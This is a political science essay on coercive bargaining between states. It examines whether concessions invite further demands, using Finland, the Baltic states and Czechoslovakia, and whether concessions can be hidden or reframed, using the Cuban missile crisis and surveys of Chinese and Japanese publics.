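The explanations imply different advice for a coercer. The table shows what each predicts if the coercer changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Demand too large | Threat too cheap | Punishment expected anyway | High cost of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target can comply in private | No effect | No effect | Helps if it shuts out people who would block relief | Helps with humiliation and punishment at home |
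| Coercer drops the part of the demand that endangers the government | Helps most | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat |
| Coercer makes a costlier threat | Hardly helps | Helps most | Can backfire | Can backfire if public |
| Coercer lifts some of the punishment first | No effect | Can backfire | Helps most | Helps if compliance then looks like a trade |

Under every explanation, a smaller demand makes compliance more likely, because the target always weighs what it would have to give up. A target's compliance after the coercer halves its demand therefore does not by itself show why the target refused before. Haun's argument implies, more specifically, that dropping a demand for a new government should matter much more than an equally large cut to other demands.

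Privacy is a better test of k, but the result depends on whom the secrecy excluded. Britain and the United States negotiated secretly with Libya in 2003. This may have spared Qaddafi some embarrassment, but it also excluded people in the coercers' own camp who might have wrecked the deal. Libya then announced publicly that it was giving up its weapons programmes. Because only the talks were secret, the case fits Pauly's argument better than the view that visible submission was the main obstacle.

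All three authors also use Iraq as evidence, and they cannot all be right about what Saddam was thinking in 2003. Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that he doubted the United States would fight for long. Yet *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* reports that Iraqi officials told visiting nuclear inspectors days before the invasion that war was coming and nothing could stop it. Saddam may have partly believed both, expecting an attack whatever he did but hoping it would stop short of Baghdad. In that case, sending more troops would have made him less hopeful of surviving a war but also more certain that complying wouldn't prevent one.

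## Do concessions bring further demands? The record

A target may refuse a demand because it fears that yielding will bring another one. Scholars often fail to separate whether leaders had this fear from whether it was justified. The fear helps explain why leaders refused, but it is weak evidence of what the coercer would have done if they had yielded.

A later demand also doesn't prove that the fear was justified, because f, the expected loss from further demands, excludes demands that the coercer would have made anyway. The ideal evidence would come from similar states that gave different answers to similar demands from the same coercer. The Soviet demands on Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in the autumn of 1939 come fairly close to this.

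### Finland refuses a base

In a secret protocol to their pact of August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union put Finland, Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere of influence. They added Lithuania a month later. Stalin still expected Germany to attack one day, and the Finnish border was only about 30 kilometres from Leningrad. Sechser writes that Stalin wanted a wider defensive zone around the city and fortified islands in the Gulf of Finland to block an attack by sea.

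In October he invited the Finns to Moscow. J. K. Paasikivi, a former prime minister who spoke Russian, led their delegation. According to jkpaasikivi.fi's *Paasikivi in Moscow*, Stalin presided at six of the seven meetings, which his biographer Stephen Kotkin calls unprecedented.

| Soviet demand | Finnish answer |
|---|---|
| A 30-year lease on Hanko, a peninsula at the mouth of the Gulf of Finland, for a naval base with 5,000 troops | Refused |
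| A large part of the Karelian Isthmus, the land between Leningrad and the Finnish city of Viipuri | Offered a much smaller part |
| Several islands in the Gulf of Finland | Offered some of them |

In exchange, Stalin offered about 5,500 square kilometres of Soviet Karelia. This was twice the area he wanted from Finland, but it was mostly thinly settled forest with little military value. He later asked for a smaller garrison at Hanko and a shorter lease, and then for nearby islands instead of the peninsula. The Finns improved their offer slightly, but the talks ended in November without agreement.

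Finland's leaders were divided. Eljas Erkko, the foreign minister, opposed a base. He and his supporters feared it would end Finland's neutrality, put Soviet troops behind the country's main defences and lead to further demands. Erkko also doubted that Stalin would go to war. Paasikivi and Marshal Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, who was to command the army, would have conceded more. Mannerheim complained that the government had always assumed Russia would be busy elsewhere if war came, and so did not have the army its foreign policy required. He almost resigned that November. Paasikivi later spoke bitterly of "Erkko's war".

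Fear of further demands was therefore one of several reasons to refuse. Hanko and the isthmus were valuable in themselves, which made x high, and Erkko's belief that Stalin was bluffing made L low. The fear was reasonable, since the concessions would have weakened Finland's defences. But Mannerheim and Paasikivi, facing the same neighbour, favoured making concessions.

They could have done so without disagreeing about Stalin. Suppose the concessions would mean a loss of 10 for Finland, and the end of its independence a loss of 100. If Finland is sure to survive a war at a loss of 40, refusing is the better choice when the chance that Stalin would go on to take the whole country after the concessions is above one in three. If the war has a 50% chance of ending Finland's independence, the expected loss from refusing rises to 70, and refusing is better only when the chance that Stalin would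 go on is above two in three. A minister who trusted the army and a marshal who did not could both have put the chance that Stalin would go on at 50% and given opposite advice.

The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November and set up a "People's Government" of Finnish communists under Otto Kuusinen. About 25,000 Finns had died by the time the two countries made peace in March 1940. Finland kept its independence and its own government, but ceded about a tenth of its territory, including Viipuri, and had to lease Hanko after all.

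Finland's resistance did not end the Soviet demands. In 1940 and 1941 the Soviet government demanded land access to Hanko, which the peace treaty had not provided for, and an agreement to demilitarise the Åland Islands. It also demanded control of a nickel mine at Petsamo in the far north and the resignation of a Finnish politician, Väinö Tanner. Finland gave way on the access and on Åland but, with German backing, refused to give up the mine. In November 1940 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told Hitler that the Soviet Union meant to settle the Finnish question as it had agreed with Germany in 1939. Hitler did not want another war in Finland and avoided giving his consent.

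### The Baltic states accept

Estonia signed a treaty allowing Soviet bases on 28 September 1939, Latvia on 5 October and Lithuania on 10 October. Each let in 20,000 to 25,000 Soviet troops, and Lithuania received the city of Vilnius, which the Soviet Union had just taken from Poland. The treaties promised to respect the three countries' sovereignty and political systems.

For some months this looked like the wiser choice. After the Winter War between the Soviet Union and Finland, Paasikivi and his colleague Väinö Voionmaa wondered whether Estonia had made the right choice after all. In June 1940, as France collapsed, the Soviet Union accused all three Baltic governments of breaking the treaties. It demanded new governments and the right to send in as many troops as it wanted. The three gave way again because Soviet garrisons were already inside their borders, and by August the Soviet Union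 had annexed them. On 30 June Molotov told Lithuania's foreign minister that small nations were fated to disappear, and that Finland too would join the Soviet family.

The three states that yielded lost their independence, while the one that fought kept it. This is the most striking evidence in the record for refusing a first demand, but there are several reasons to treat it with caution.

Stalin may have wanted different things from different countries, or changed his mind. Georgi Dimitrov, who headed the Communist International, wrote in his diary in October 1939 that Stalin planned to respect the Baltic states' internal regimes and not to impose the Soviet system on them yet. If Stalin meant this, he may have decided on annexation only when Germany defeated France. If he had planned it from the start, the treaties made annexation easier but did not cause it. His aims in Finland are also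 unclear. Kuusinen's government suggests that he wanted the whole country by December, but he had just failed to get a much smaller concession, and he dropped Kuusinen in March. In January 1941 Paasikivi could not tell whether Moscow meant to keep the peace treaty or to destroy Finland as it had destroyed the Baltic states.

Finland also had advantages that the Baltic states lacked. It was larger, its forests and lakes were hard to attack through, and it had foreign sympathy. Spencer (2015) writes in *Stalinism and the Soviet-Finnish War of 1939-40* that Britain and France were on the brink of intervening by the end of the war. Stalin may have made peace to avoid fighting them, in which case Finland's survival owed as much to its potential allies as to its reputation for resolve. The Baltic states might have lost their independence in 1939 if they had refused Soviet demands, so yielding may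 have gained them a few months.

Finland's later history complicates the comparison further. Under the 1944 armistice, it leased the Soviet Union another naval base, at Porkkala, which is closer to Helsinki than Hanko is. In September 1955 the Soviet government announced that it would return the base early, and in exchange Paasikivi, by then president, extended the two countries' friendship treaty by twenty years. So a Soviet base on Finnish soil did not have to lead to annexation. But Finland had fought two wars by then, and the Soviet leadership under Nikita Khrushchev had its own reasons to improve relations with the West.

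### Czechoslovakia

In September 1938 Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to give Germany the Sudetenland, a border region where about three million Germans lived. Hitler had said publicly that this was his last territorial demand in Europe. Within days Poland took the district of Teschen by ultimatum, and in November Hungary received southern Slovakia. In March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands.

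The concession made the next demands harder to resist, because Czechoslovakia's border fortifications lay in the territory it gave up. But Hitler had told his generals in May 1938, months before the Munich agreement, that he intended to destroy the country. The agreement therefore did not give him that aim, though it may have made him more confident. Poland and Hungary had wanted parts of Czechoslovakia for years and took them when it could no longer defend itself. They did not need to learn anything about Czech resolve, which was untested because the country's allies had made it yield.

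People remember Munich and the Baltic treaties because they ended so badly. Concessions that settled a dispute, such as Britain's retreats before the United States around 1900, are less famous. A list of well-known cases will therefore make yielding look more dangerous than it usually is. A larger, less selective set should give a better estimate of the danger.

### Whether targets fear further demands

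In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser examined whether the targets of more than 200 threats yielded more often to coercers that would have found it hard to make another demand, because he could not observe what the targets feared. In a 2014 talk at UCSB on an earlier version of the paper, he named three signs that a coercer is likely to make further demands: it is close by, it has a history of aggression, and it can project military power over a distance.

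*Democracies and compellence* (Terpstra 2020), a master's thesis that uses the same dataset, reports two of the published results. Coercers with higher military spending succeeded less often, and those separated from the target by a body of water other than a river succeeded more often. Both results fit the idea that targets resist when they expect to face the same coercer again.

The result about water is more persuasive than it may look. An attack across the sea is usually harder than one across a land border, so a threat from overseas should be less frightening, and L should be lower. If L were all that mattered, overseas coercers would succeed less often than those that share a land border with the target. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* similarly notes that some of Sechser's signs of future aggression also make a threat more believable, which should encourage the target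 to comply.

Other explanations are possible. Neighbours often want territory, while distant states tend to want something less vital, such as compensation or a change of policy. Neighbours with a history of aggression are also likely to be hated, so giving in to them may be more humiliating. In the model, x or h could produce the pattern that Sechser attributes to f. He acknowledges that his data cannot directly prove that fear of further demands is the cause.

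The thesis compares Iceland's threats against Britain with Japan's against China. Iceland threatened Britain twice during the Cod Wars, their disputes over fishing rights between the 1950s and the 1970s. Britain had little reason to think that a small, distant island would follow a success with bigger demands, and it eventually accepted Iceland's fishing limits. Japan was a strong and aggressive neighbour of China and threatened it 19 times between 1928 and 1937. China resisted 15 of the threats, so it complied with at most 21% of them, about half the average rate for the dataset.

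China may well have resisted because it feared more demands, but its refusals did not stop them. Japan kept making threats and then launched a full-scale invasion in 1937. This fits the view of Cebul and his co-authors that a target may refuse because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does. Such a target has no hope of deterring the coercer and holds on to what it has for as long as it can.

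Their survey experiment is better evidence that the fear affects decisions. Americans were less willing to resist China when told it had shown restraint in the past. The researchers assigned China's history at random, so the difference cannot simply reflect a more valuable territory or an older hatred.

How much a target fears the next demand may also depend on its political system. Viskupic and Atkinson (2018), in *When states resist*, expected democracies to comply more readily as the balance of power shifts in their favour. They reasoned that democratic leaders stay in office by providing public goods, including security. Giving in to a stronger neighbour may leave the country less safe later, while conceding to a weaker state carries little such risk. According to Terpstra, they found that democracies were more likely to resist powerful neighbours that had behaved aggressively.

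Great powers also fear that giving way will invite further demands. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo in which protecting America's reputation made up 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam. Twenty years later, Mikhail Gorbachev named damage to the Soviet Union's reputation as one of the main objections to leaving Afghanistan. Abandoning a war differs from obeying an ultimatum, and leaders sometimes mention reputation to justify what they want to do anyway. But the memo is more believable than a speech because it was internal.

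Leaders differ a good deal in how much weight they give to reputation. President Carter resisted his national security adviser's calls to fight for the sake of reputation, while President Clinton often invoked reputation in crises. President Obama thought that proving a willingness to bomb someone was about the worst reason to use force. If these differences reflect what the presidents believed, f depends partly on who is in office, and a coercer cannot infer it from geography or military spending.

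### Whether coercers exploit a retreat

Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), and Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), doubt that this fear is well founded. Mercer draws on psychology to argue that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by the other side's character and behaviour they like by its circumstances. A coercer likes concessions, so it will probably decide that a target that gave way had no choice. It will then have little reason to expect the target to give way next time, when the circumstances may be different. By the same logic, a target that stands firm annoys the coercer and may get a reputation for resolve. If the target gives way, an ally that hoped it would resist may conclude that the target is weak.

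Press contrasts two theories of how leaders judge whether an opponent will stand firm, one based on its past behavior and the other on its present military power and its interest in the dispute. In case studies of Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American leaders during the Cold War, he found no evidence that they based their predictions on whether an opponent had backed down in earlier crises.

Hitler is a difficult case for Press. In August 1939 he told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were "little worms". He seems to have inferred from their past concessions that they were weak, which Press thinks leaders rarely do. But he also spent much of the speech on how little Britain and France could do to help Poland, which fits Press's theory. Since both considerations pointed towards war, it's hard to say how much Munich influenced his decision.

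Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the sceptics could miss the influence of a state's past behaviour by counting only explicit references to earlier crises. Leaders in a crisis often discuss an opponent's resolve without mentioning its past, but their estimate may come from that past. Saddam Hussein doubted that Americans would accept heavy casualties, and he pointed to their withdrawal from Lebanon after a 1983 attack on their marines.

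They also argue that a retreat has its largest effect before a crisis begins. A state considering a demand has little other evidence of how the target will respond, but once the crisis is under way, it can watch the target's diplomacy and troop movements. In 1982 Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, cited British conduct from Suez to Rhodesia as a reason to expect that Britain would negotiate over the Falkland Islands. Argentina invaded and then found that Britain would fight. Someone who studied only the crisis would conclude that Britain's earlier retreats had not mattered, even though there might have been no crisis without them.

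*Revisiting Reputation* (2015) examined which countries faced new challenges after a dispute. Countries that had given in were twice as likely to face another challenge as those that had stood firm or fought. Countries that fought and won faced fewer. The effect was about as large as the reduction in the risk of conflict between two countries when both are democracies. Giving in emboldened the same opponent most, but other states also became more likely to issue challenges, and the effect continued after a new leader took office.

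This is the best evidence that the fear is often justified. Whether a doubled risk is worth a fight depends on how large the initial risk was. The target in the earlier example would lose 6 by meeting a demand and 10 by refusing, and it expects three later rounds. If its chance of a new demand in each round is 10% after refusing and 20% after yielding, f is about 1.5 and the target yields. If the chances are 30% and 60%, f is about 4.4 and it refuses. A state in a bitter rivalry may therefore be unable to accept a doubled risk that a state with a quiet neighbour can accept.

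The doubling may also have causes other than reputation. States that give in are often weak or have unusually aggressive enemies, and either would bring more challenges even if nobody remembered the concession. Researchers can adjust for measured military strength but not for everything a coercer knew about its target. A concession can also invite new challenges by making a state weaker, as it did Czechoslovakia. Reputational damage and weakening both result from yielding, so a target deciding whether to yield need not distinguish between them unless the demand would leave its strength unchanged. If weakening explains most of the doubling, yielding to such a demand should bring little extra risk.

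The researchers disagree partly because they ask different questions. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo criticised Pfundstein Chamberlain's findings, and she replied in War on the Rocks that she had tested only a reputation for acting on military threats. She accepted that a country which never kept its commitments would struggle to make others take its demands seriously. Press's work mostly concerns whether leaders believe a threat during a crisis. States can face more demands after a retreat even if leaders rarely mention the retreat when they discuss a threat.

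*Selling Schelling Short*, which defends Schelling against these critics, concludes that reputation matters most when the same two states expect to meet again, but that military power and the interests at stake count in every crisis. This agrees with the finding that a retreat emboldens the same opponent most. A target therefore has more reason to worry about its current coercer than about other states that might be watching, though Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did find some effect on those states.

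Trouble can also come long after a concession. In 2003 Qaddafi asked for and received assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him if he gave up his nuclear programme. Eight years later the United States joined a military intervention against his government. Cebul and his co-authors say that it arguably broke its word. The concession probably did not cause the intervention, which followed an uprising that nobody had foreseen in 2003. But it may have deprived Qaddafi of a weapon that would have prevented the intervention, and other governments may see that as a reason to keep their nuclear programmes.

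### Economic threats

There is much less evidence on whether a state that yields to sanctions or tariffs will face more of them. Drezner's work on sanctions shows why targets might expect more, but most of the research on reputation in economic disputes concerns the coercer's reputation. Kleinberg (2008) argues in *Reputations in Economic Coercion* that a state's past conduct with sanctions affects whether its later threats succeed. If a record of imposing sanctions makes a state's threats more believable, that record raises L. But it does not follow that a target that gave in once will be threatened again.

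Sechser's quantitative research, as the University of Virginia reports it, suggests that carrying out threats does little for a coercer's reputation and has considerable drawbacks. One possible reason is that a state that often uses force looks as if it will not stop at one demand.

In *Coercive Trade Policy*, Anesi and Facchini model a government that presses another to change its trade practices. To show resolve, the coercer demands a large concession, which the target refuses. If the coercer can commit itself to an international body's dispute procedure, the procedure limits how much it can gain by signalling resolve. Compliance then becomes more likely, even though the body cannot enforce its rulings. In the model, this limit works by keeping x down. A ruling that specifies exactly what the target must change might also reduce f, because the target would know when it had done enough,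 but only if the coercer accepts the ruling as final.

The results on military threats apply only partly to economic ones. Water between two countries makes an invasion harder but hardly affects a tariff, so Sechser's measure of distance would be of little use. A better sign that an economic coercer can make further demands is that the target still depends on the coercer's market, banks or supplies after complying.

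Economic threats are also easier to make and repeat than threats of war, so a target may expect more rounds, which raises f. But many economic concessions are easier to reverse than a surrender of land. A government that lowers a tariff under pressure can raise it again if the coercer breaks its promise, whereas the Baltic governments could not expel the Soviet garrisons. The military results are most relevant to demands for economic concessions that would be hard to reverse and would leave the target more dependent on the coercer, such as selling a port or closing an industry that competes with the coercer's own.

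## Can a concession be hidden or presented as something else?

A target that fears humiliation or punishment at home may still yield if it has a face-saving way to comply, one that need not look like submission. It can keep the concession secret, or concede openly and give a reason other than the threat. Both lower k, the harm the target suffers by yielding, without changing what the coercer demands.

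### Vague and private demands

Schelling thought that a coercer should sometimes avoid being too explicit about what it wants, because vague demands, though harder to understand, can be less embarrassing to meet. His example in *The Art of Commitment* is the American bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965. The press criticised President Johnson for leaving his objectives unclear, since the North could hardly comply without knowing what he wanted. Schelling replied that if European journalists had known exactly what Johnson was demanding, they could also have seen the North do it. Schelling did not know whether the administration was vague on purpose, was unsure what to ask for, or had been explicit in private.

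A coercer with a good private channel can tell the target exactly what to do while leaving outsiders unsure what it demanded. If the coercer relies on a vague public demand instead, the target is also unsure. Schelling complained that coercers explain at length what they will do to a disobedient target but say too little about what would satisfy them. A target that cannot tell when it has done enough has less reason to think the pressure will stop.

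Suppose that for a clear demand x is 6 and k is 5, so the target would lose 11 by complying. The threatened harm is 20, and the target thinks it has a 70% chance of suffering it if it refuses and a 10% chance if it complies. L is then 12, so the target complies. A vaguer demand might reduce k to 3, which lowers the loss from complying to 9. But if the target now sees a 30% chance of punishment even after it complies, L falls to 8, and it refuses even though the vaguer demand is less embarrassing.

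A coercer can also demand a result and leave the method to the target, as a father does when he tells his son to get better grades. Washington may not have known which kinds of help mattered most to the Vietcong, and Hanoi may not have known how far it could control them. A demand for a quieter war in the South would have let Hanoi reduce its support gradually, with no single act that looked like surrender. But results are hard to interpret. Schelling observed that a country told by a donor to eliminate corruption may try and fail, or succeed without trying. This uncertainty protects the target's pride, but it also makes it hard for the coercer to know when to stop.

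A state can convey a demand without an ultimatum by applying pressure that is closely connected with what it wants. Schelling imagined the Soviet Union harassing an airline to stop its flights to Berlin. If the Soviets harassed planes in the Berlin air corridor, the airline would understand that its polar routes were not at issue. If they harassed the polar flights instead, they would have to say what they wanted, and the airline might suspect that they would make further demands before stopping. Outsiders can often see the connection between the pressure and the demand too.

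### Why a private threat can work as well as a public one

Audience-cost theory seems to count against private threats, because a leader who threatens in private can drop the threat without being punished at home. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, showed that this changes if the target's leader has an audience too. A simple version of such a game has three moves:

1. The coercer makes a public threat, a private threat or no threat.
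2. The target yields or refuses.
3. If the target refuses, the coercer fights or backs down.

A leader who backs down from a threat and a leader who yields to one both suffer politically at home if the threat was public, but not if it was private.

Suppose the target would lose 20 in a war and sees a 60% chance that the coercer is determined enough to fight. A half-hearted coercer would lose 5 by fighting, so it would drop a private threat if the target refused. But if it would lose 7 at home by abandoning a public threat, it would rather fight. The private threat is therefore 60% credible and the public one fully credible, so L, the target's expected loss from refusing, is 12 under the private threat and 20 under the public one.

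The target will meet a private demand if x is at most 12. It will meet a public demand if x plus a, the leader's punishment at home, is at most 20.

| Punishment for yielding in public (a) | Largest demand that works in private | Largest demand that works in public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 |

In the middle row, the less credible threat works just as well as the fully credible one, which is Kurizaki's main result. In the bottom row, the target would meet a demand worth 10 in private but go to war over it in public. Secrecy lets its leader give way without being punished for it at home, which avoids a war that the dispute does not justify. In the top row, the leader has little to fear from his public, and the coercer does better to threaten openly.

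Secrecy works best when it barely reduces the credibility of the threat. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) reports a survey experiment in which Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Public and private threats both made them think it more likely, and the effect of public threats was only slightly larger. If officials react the same way, even a moderate fear of punishment at home would make a private threat the better choice.

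Some officials may react differently. In Chubb's survey of experts in nine countries, the Americans were the most confident that China would back down while the imagined crisis stayed private. When Beijing went public, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those from the other six countries to raise their estimate of its resolve. A private Chinese threat might therefore lose more of its force in Washington than in Asian capitals. Private threats are also easy to make, so a target that receives many may stop believing them. If the chance that the coercer would fight were 40% instead of 60%, L would be only 8, and no demand above 8 would work in private.

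Kurizaki illustrates his argument with the Alaskan border dispute, one of Britain's retreats before the United States. In 1903 the two governments referred the dispute to six jurists, three of them American, two Canadian and one English. President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that he would impose the American line by force if the jurists failed to agree. The English judge sided with the Americans on most points. Because the threat was private and the decision took a legal form, the British government never had to announce that it had yielded. The Canadian members refused to sign the award, however, and many Canadians blamed Britain for sacrificing their interests.

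### The Cuban missile crisis

The United States made the best-known hidden concession while publicly coercing the Soviet Union. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced on television that there were Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. He demanded their removal and sent the navy to stop further deliveries. The demand was specific. As Schelling noted, the American government knew what it wanted, the Soviet Union could comply, and both sides knew roughly how long compliance would take and how to check it.

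The Soviet government's first concession in the Cuban missile crisis was less conspicuous than its second. To comply with the blockade, its ships only had to turn around or let the U.S. Navy inspect them, and Schelling observed that the diplomatic damage proved bearable. But the blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, which the Soviet Union had to dismantle and ship home publicly.

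On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he could withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day Moscow broadcast a second message, which also asked for the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy now faced a demand as well as making one. The Jupiters were already obsolete, so x was small for him. But k was large, because if he had openly given them up under pressure, he would have seemed to be trading away an ally's defences to protect his own country.

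That evening Kennedy replied to the first message and agreed to promise not to invade Cuba. His brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, but that this could not be part of any public agreement. The few advisers who knew of the offer had agreed that it would lapse if Moscow mentioned it. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal from Cuba on 28 October. He then put the Turkish part of the deal in a letter, which Robert Kennedy handed back. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

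The Americans hid the connection between the Jupiter missiles' removal and Cuba, but did not try to hide the removal itself, which would have been difficult. The delay of several months helped, and they had a plausible alternative reason for the removal because submarines could take over the missiles' task. Senior officials told Congress in early 1963 that there had been no deal.

Disguising a concession can work even when many people suspect the truth, as long as they cannot prove it. Schelling wrote in a 1966 footnote that there was a "widespread suspicion", which nobody could effectively dispel, that the removal of American missiles from Turkey was part of a bargain. He mentioned it to show how easily any positive action comes to look like compliance. In another footnote, he said that the Soviet Union had tried to connect the missiles in Cuba with those in Turkey, but that the connection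 was evidently not persuasive enough for it to risk putting pressure on Turkey. He may have been right about why the Soviet Union did not act against Turkey. But Kennedy had accepted the connection, and Schelling, one of the leading analysts of the crisis, still did not know this almost four years later.

Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published posthumously in 1969, described his conversation with Dobrynin but denied that there had been a bargain. In 1982, six former officials acknowledged the private assurance. In 1989, Theodore Sorensen, who had edited the memoir, admitted removing passages that showed the missiles in Turkey were an explicit part of the deal. The administration's secret therefore lasted about twenty years, until long after disclosure could have hurt the president who made the promise.

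Many people concluded that Khrushchev had retreated simply because Kennedy stood firm. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that the secrecy had misled the administration's colleagues, successors and allies on this point. Lyndon Johnson, then vice-president, was not at the meeting where the advisers agreed on the offer. This mistaken belief may have led his administration to expect too much from steady pressure on North Vietnam, although he had many other reasons to escalate there.

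The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that secrecy can make a concession acceptable to the leader who makes it. It is weaker evidence that the hidden concession ended the crisis, since Khrushchev seems to have been ready to settle without it. Secrecy also did not reduce the damage Khrushchev suffered by yielding, because he could not tell people that he had got the American missiles out of Turkey, which would have made the outcome look more like an exchange.

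### Explaining an open concession

Most concessions are too visible to hide, so leaders have to justify them. In 2015 Quek and Johnston asked people in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader makes concessions. They compared approval of a leader who simply made the concessions with approval of one who made them in a particular way.

| How the leader backs down | Approval compared with the baseline |
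|---|---|
| Promises economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| Says that China is a peaceful nation | Higher |
| Points to what a conflict would cost China's development | Higher |
| Accepts mediation by the United Nations | Higher |
| Gives way in the face of American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fifth rows, which both give China a reason to avoid a conflict that would harm it. But a leader who talks about development can present the decision as his own judgement of what is good for China, while one who gives way to American threats seems to be letting a foreign power decide. This supports Schelling's view that pressure changes what a concession means. Quek and Johnston warn that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, a US strategy of threatening China with serious harm could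 make it harder for them to back down.

The experiment does not settle whether leaders are constrained in this way. A leader who gives way to an American threat also does not have to say so. If the threat was private, he can tell the public he is protecting China's development, and the experiment suggests that this would raise his approval. The result is therefore a stronger argument against public threats than against threats in general. It may also depend on the United States being an outsider to the dispute, since the conflict in the scenario was with Japan.

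Nguyen Cao's experiment in Japan, whose scenario has China occupying one of the Senkaku Islands, gave a different result for threats. The table includes the justifications described earlier and those involving the United Nations and an international court.

| Reason the Japanese government gives for backing down | Change in approval (percentage points) | Average rating (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No reason (21% approve) | – | −0.52 |
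| China is threatening economic sanctions | +1 | −0.45 |
| The United Nations should mediate | +14 | −0.14 |
| China is threatening war | +15 | −0.17 |
| Retaking the island would cause heavy casualties | +17 | −0.07 |
| Japan will take China to an international court | +21 | 0.08 |

Japanese respondents accepted a Chinese threat of war as a reason for retreating, whereas Chinese respondents thought worse of their leader for retreating under an American threat. Japan's strong anti-war sentiment may explain the difference. Alternatively, people may see a threat from an opponent as a fact of the dispute but one from an outsider as interference. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, but the Japanese responses suggest that not every public resents yielding to force.

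Economic costs also had different effects in the two countries, helping the leader in China but not in Japan. Nguyen Cao suggests this may be because the Japanese remember coping with China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2010, or because money seems less important once territory is gone.

Kohama and colleagues had earlier tested United Nations mediation in Japan with a milder crisis in which no territory changed hands. Nguyen Cao reports that about 45% of their respondents approved of backing down without a reason, and about 60% approved if the United Nations mediated. In his own survey, in which Japan lost an island, the figures were 21% and 35%. Mediation added about 15 points in both surveys, but approval was about 25 points lower when Japan had lost territory. The surveys differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a coercer seeking compliance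 can gain more by limiting what the target has to give up than by helping it find a good excuse.

A government that expects to give way can also cover its retreat by denouncing the coercer loudly, as long as it does not say what it will do. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* describes two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing.

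A government can also present a concession as one half of an exchange. The Carter Center's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) asked Chinese people about hypothetical proposals from the Philippines that would have China back down on claims in the South China Sea. When Manila offered to reduce its military cooperation with the United States in return, 43% favoured negotiating, the most common answer. The figure was the same when Manila offered to end its defence treaty with Washington. These respondents were willing to bargain over territory, which governments often describe as beyond compromise, but they expected something valuable for it.

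They seem much less willing to give way to economic pressure. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, which drew on a survey of 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026, reports that the public expected the United States to treat China as an equal trading partner. If Washington escalated tariffs or imposed new export sanctions, they were willing to make sacrifices rather than capitulate. The surveys asked about different disputes, so they do not prove that the form of the demand made the difference, but they are consistent with Quek and Johnston's finding that people object most to a concession that appears forced on them.

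### Courts and mediators

A leader can also let someone else take responsibility for the decision. Schelling noted that a government may need to shift authority or blame to others in order to yield. Todd Allee and Paul Huth argued in 2006 that leaders use international legal rulings as political cover at home. If a leader gives up territory in negotiations, his opponents can blame him for not holding out for more. If a court awards the territory to the other side, he can say that he is obeying the law. Kyle Beardsley has made a similar argument about mediators, who can propose a concession that neither leader would dare to suggest.

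Nguyen Cao's results fit this argument, since going to court was the only response that brought the government's average rating above zero. He suggests that a court may be popular because people tend to see international courts as legitimate, or to trust them as they trust their own courts. But he also classes a lawsuit as limited retaliation, because it publicly names China as the wrongdoer, and he thinks many Japanese expect to win. His respondents approved of a government that sued, but they might be much less pleased with one that lost the case and obeyed the ruling.

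Argentina's dispute with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel suggests that a mediator can make a concession easier to accept. In 1977 an arbitration awarded the islands to Chile. Argentina's military government rejected the award and came close to invading in December 1978. The two countries then accepted mediation by the Pope, and in 1984 they signed a treaty that left the islands with Chile. More than 80% of Argentine voters supported it in a referendum. The Pope's great moral authority in both countries probably helped, but Argentina had also lost the Falklands War in the meantime and replaced its military rulers with an elected government, so mediation doesn't fully explain the change.

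Public support for arbitration does not mean that a government will use it. In a survey reported in The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014), more than 61% of Chinese respondents approved of submitting maritime disputes to United Nations arbitration, and more than 57% approved of negotiating a compromise. Yet Beijing refused to take part in the case the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and rejected the ruling against it in 2016. Many of the same respondents must also have liked tougher options, since more than 80% favoured popular activism and more international publicity for China's position. Still, the survey gives little reason to think fear of the public forced Beijing to reject the ruling. Beijing may have valued its claims more than anything it would gain by complying.

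A court also provides good cover only if it might rule for the target, so the coercer has to accept some risk of losing. If the result looks fixed in advance, as it did to many Canadians in 1903, a leader who obeys the ruling will seem to have obeyed the coercer. Courts are also slow. Schelling pointed out that an intense crisis can end only on conditions the target can meet quickly. A coercer that offers to let a court settle the dispute must either suspend its pressure for months or years, or find a form of pressure it can keep up for that long.

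### When concealment fails

The more people a concession involves, the harder it is to hide. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) models a hostile state that pretends to be friendly while hiding its plans. Its officials have to communicate to carry out the plans, which risks exposing them to outsiders. The state can reduce this risk by monitoring its own people and restricting whom they may talk to, but these restrictions make the policy less effective. A leader who hides a concession has much the same problem. Kennedy's promise needed only a few advisers and one ambassador, whereas an agreement to shut down a large weapons programme would need thousands of people, many of whom might hate it.

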